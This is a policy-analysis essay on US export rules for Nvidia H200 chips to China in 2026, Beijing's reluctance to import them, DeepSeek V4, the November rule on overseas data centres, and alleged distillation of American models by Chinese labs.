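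Liu's point about buying in order to build answers the argument about CUDA well. The burden of switching falls on companies, and Beijing is prepared to impose it on them. In ITIF's own example, Beijing banned its companies from buying Nvidia products in September 2025, after Washington had cleared the H20 and even though Chinese chips lagged behind. Beijing is therefore unlikely to let the H200 make China dependent again. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had made the same objection to the H20 sales, and Horowitz told the CFR briefing that attempts to drive out Chinese producers by flooding their market had failed for decades in every other kind of product.

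Liu writes about China as a single buyer and ignores the differences between Chinese companies' interests and Beijing's. ITIF's argument is stronger where those interests differ. Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing their government for access to the H200, and large purchases would tie more of their software to CUDA whatever Beijing intended. But Beijing would have to let the chips in, and in April 2026 Trivium China (2026) reported that, according to the US commerce secretary, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

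## DeepSeek V4 and the chip trade in 2026

On 13 January 2026 the US Commerce Department turned Trump's H200 announcement into a regulation. Ten months later only a small share of the chips had reached Chinese companies, and for most of that time Beijing was the main obstacle. Supporters and critics of the sale had mostly assumed that China would buy the chips in bulk once Washington allowed it.

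### The January rule

The rule sets ceilings for a chip's memory speed and its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, below the ceiling of 21,000.

McGuire sets out the conditions in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*. For each type of chip, China may receive no more than half the number that the maker ships to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order and that no military or intelligence service will use the chips. It must also vouch for how the buyer screens its own customers. The department still presumes that it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned data centres outside China.

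McGuire calls the rule "strategically incoherent". He argues that if officials apply it strictly, it blocks nearly all sales, because advanced memory is so scarce that any chip made for China could delay an American one. If they apply it loosely, it protects very little, because the department could hardly prove that an exporter had knowingly signed a false certificate. McGuire put the cap at about a million H200s, a little above the IAPS estimate of 890,000. IAPS also calculated that 280,000 of the chips would let DeepSeek match Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as it stood in March 2026. With 100,000, IAPS found, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month.

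### Where the H200s went

In February, safeguards in the process were still delaying the sales, according to Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled*. By mid-May, Washington had issued licences for 750,000 H200s, but they had stalled in China, McGuire said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* on that month's Trump–Xi summit. He thought these chips would have about twice the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year.

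In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, and Beijing approved them case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland.

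AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) gives the latest count. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Less than two weeks later Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter to 25 October.

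These figures are hard to reconcile. $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China, or roughly $35,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, which is much closer to the total for several companies with 10,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the figure of 600,000, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

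### Why Beijing held back

Reuters asked two Chinese ministries about the stockpile, and neither replied. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, Beijing cited security concerns when it discouraged purchases of the weaker H20 in 2025. The closest thing to an official explanation for the H200 came from Trump, who said on his way home from the May summit that Xi had told him he wanted China to make its own chips.

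In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The total might be under 200,000, and the officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for running the finished models. This division makes sense for a government trying to build a chip industry, because Chinese chips are weakest at training, and running models gives Chinese chipmakers a large market.

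The episode supports Liu's claim that Beijing is seeking independence from American chips. A government that only wanted as much computing power as possible would have taken all 750,000. McGuire thought buying was plainly in China's interest and told the May briefing that the refusal still surprised him. He suspected that Beijing was overestimating what its own factories could produce.

Events gave less support to Liu's other claim, that China buys American chips to learn. The companies that received H200s used them to train models, as she described, but on a small scale. Her warning that China could soon compete on nearly equal terms depended on China buying millions of chips, and Beijing refused even a much smaller number. It evidently cared more about keeping customers for Huawei than about letting its laboratories learn faster.

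The refusal may also have harmed Beijing less than it seems. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. But companies still wanted the H200. By the end of October, the price of an H200 server in China had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan.

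### What "strategic stability" means for chips

Liu had expected the May summit to leave disputes like this one open. Just before it, she wrote in *Different Objectives, Same Photo Op* that the visit would let both governments claim stability without addressing the sources of instability. At the briefing afterwards, she said export controls and technology restrictions were still in place and that China was ready to compete indefinitely.

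Liu's fullest account is *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (18 May 2026). Both governments said they wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but Liu argues that they meant different things. In Washington the phrase often means reducing the risk of a crisis between rivals, and the White House presented the summit mainly as a collection of deals on aircraft, farm goods and rare earths. Beijing wants more from the United States, which would have to keep competition within "proper limits", respect China's core interests, Taiwan above all, and stop defining the relationship mainly by competition.

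Liu doesn't apply the two definitions of stability to chips, but they lead to different conclusions there. Washington could tighten export controls and still consider the relationship stable as long as the two sides kept talking, while Beijing could call the same step a breach. Doshi made a similar point at the briefing, saying that Beijing seemed to want a baseline that would let it present later competitive moves as violations.

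The commentary covers technology only briefly. Liu writes that a new US–China Board of Trade seems intended for "non-sensitive goods", which would leave advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls "outside the room". She thinks these issues could come up again in a second body, the Board of Investment, where Beijing might press Washington to loosen restrictions in exchange for purchases. This extends her December argument about Washington bargaining away its controls. She thinks Xi can accept some commercial concessions because he mainly wants time to strengthen China's position.

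McGuire's remarks at the briefing suggest that Xi was getting what he wanted. He said Washington had frozen new technology controls while China kept its licensing system for rare earths. The freeze helped Beijing, and McGuire expected it to last at least until September.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4, its first model with a new architecture since R1, on 24 April, about three weeks before the summit. The Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, and can take in a million tokens at once. Processing that much text normally takes a lot of computation because a language model relates each token to those before it, so the work per token grows as the text gets longer. DeepSeek changed this part of the design, known as attention, and cut the computation needed for long texts to a fraction of V3's.

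McGuire, Horowitz and Jessica Brandt, who works on technology and national security, assessed the model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Liu was not one of the three fellows.

DeepSeek's technical paper compares V4's reasoning and agentic abilities to those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then about half a year old. The paper puts V4 three to six months behind the best models. According to Horowitz, V4 cost no more than a quarter as much as its American competitors, although McGuire notes that two Chinese models of similar quality, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1, were even cheaper.

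DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly because Beijing told it to. It did not disclose which chips it used to train V4, though it had done so for V3. US officials say it used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. DeepSeek had a reason to prefer Nvidia chips for training. Its researchers had found that Huawei's best chip performed only 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to McGuire's earlier work on China's chip deficit.

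McGuire sees V4 as evidence that the American lead is holding at about seven months and that the controls are working. The lag alone doesn't show that the controls are working, since a company can be half a year behind for reasons other than chips. And if the officials are right about the Blackwells, V4 was a test of leaky controls. DeepSeek's admission that it had too few chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers is better evidence for his view. This is a direct effect of the shortage that Liang had complained about before R1. McGuire accepts that the controls leak and argues that closing the gaps would stretch the lead from months to years, but V4 isn't enough to tell whether he is right about that.

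He also argues that a low price doesn't matter if DeepSeek can't serve many customers. That is true of DeepSeek's own service, but V4 is open-weight, so a company in Brazil or Indonesia with its own chips can run it without waiting for DeepSeek to get more chips.

This is why Horowitz, who agrees that V4 trails the American frontier, thinks the race to get AI into use across economies and armed forces matters more than the race to build the best model. A cheap, open model that is good enough may spread faster than a better one, especially in poorer countries. Chinese models already have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a developer can download a model to try it and never use it again. Still, chip controls do little to stop a model from spreading once its parameters are public.

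Brandt also puts the American lead at about seven months and regards V4 as a modest advance on other Chinese models. Her main concern is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The day before V4 came out, the White House accused mainly Chinese organisations of doing this on an industrial scale, and many observers thought DeepSeek was the main target. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had made similar accusations. Horowitz cites an allegation that more than 24,000 fake accounts were used for 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples in the later training of R1.

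Brandt wants Washington to consider financial sanctions on the companies responsible and to put them on its trade blacklist, because they face few consequences now. Nobody has shown how much of V4's ability came from distillation, so it is hard to say how far behind DeepSeek would be without it. More than one company is clearly using the practice. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. Distillation lets Chinese laboratories learn from American technology without importing chips, which may help explain why Beijing could be so relaxed about the H200.

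### The November rule and the delays

Earlier US controls governed where a chip went, so a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them from China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against such arrangements, which took effect three days later. Overseas data centres must now identify the end users when they serve companies from China and certain other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters also need additional licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion.

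Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in the Korean outlet iNews24 that a licence is required when one data centre, or several connected ones, would supply more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Renting through a middleman counts too. At 15,800 TPP per H200, the limit is about 760 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing power per chip, so the limit is a little over a third of that cluster. That is enough for modest jobs but not for training a leading model. The recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use are exempt.

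The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi again. That day he also suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the wish for stability delayed at least one control, much as Liu's account would suggest, although it did not prevent the broader rule.

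A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the rule could delay releases by two of DeepSeek's rivals, citing people familiar with the matter. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The model was late partly because American companies had better safeguards against distillation, and the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad.

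The new rule can't explain why Zhipu was already behind schedule, so private companies' defences partly caused the clearest delay so far. Moonshot's delay is a worst-case forecast. Still, both reports are evidence that controls affect Chinese AI. If Chinese chips could easily replace rented American ones, Moonshot would have no reason to expect its releases to take twice as long.

Doubling the time between a Chinese laboratory's releases from six months to 12 would less than double its average lag behind the best American model. Suppose each new Chinese model is seven months behind at release, and the frontier keeps moving. The laboratory would be ten months behind on average if it released a model every six months, and 13 months behind if it released one every 12 months. The difference would be more than three months if slower training also left each new model further behind at release.

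The delays also don't contradict Liu's narrower claim that Washington cannot stop China's pursuit of self-sufficiency. Losing rented chips gives Chinese companies another reason to want domestic ones and, as Villasenor argued about DeepSeek, encourages them to use computing power more efficiently. In the same week as the reported delays, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

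Smuggling may also weaken the new rule. At the end of November, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that a data centre in China had a rack of GB300s, among Nvidia's most powerful products. But one rack holds only 72 chips, and a laboratory would need many racks to replace a large overseas cluster.

If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, McGuire's estimate from May implies that they have about 1.6 times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. By letting them in, Beijing could make up for much of the computing power its companies lose abroad. If it still keeps them out, that will be stronger evidence for Liu's view of its priorities than its refusals earlier in the year, when Chinese laboratories could more easily rent the chips they were not allowed to import.
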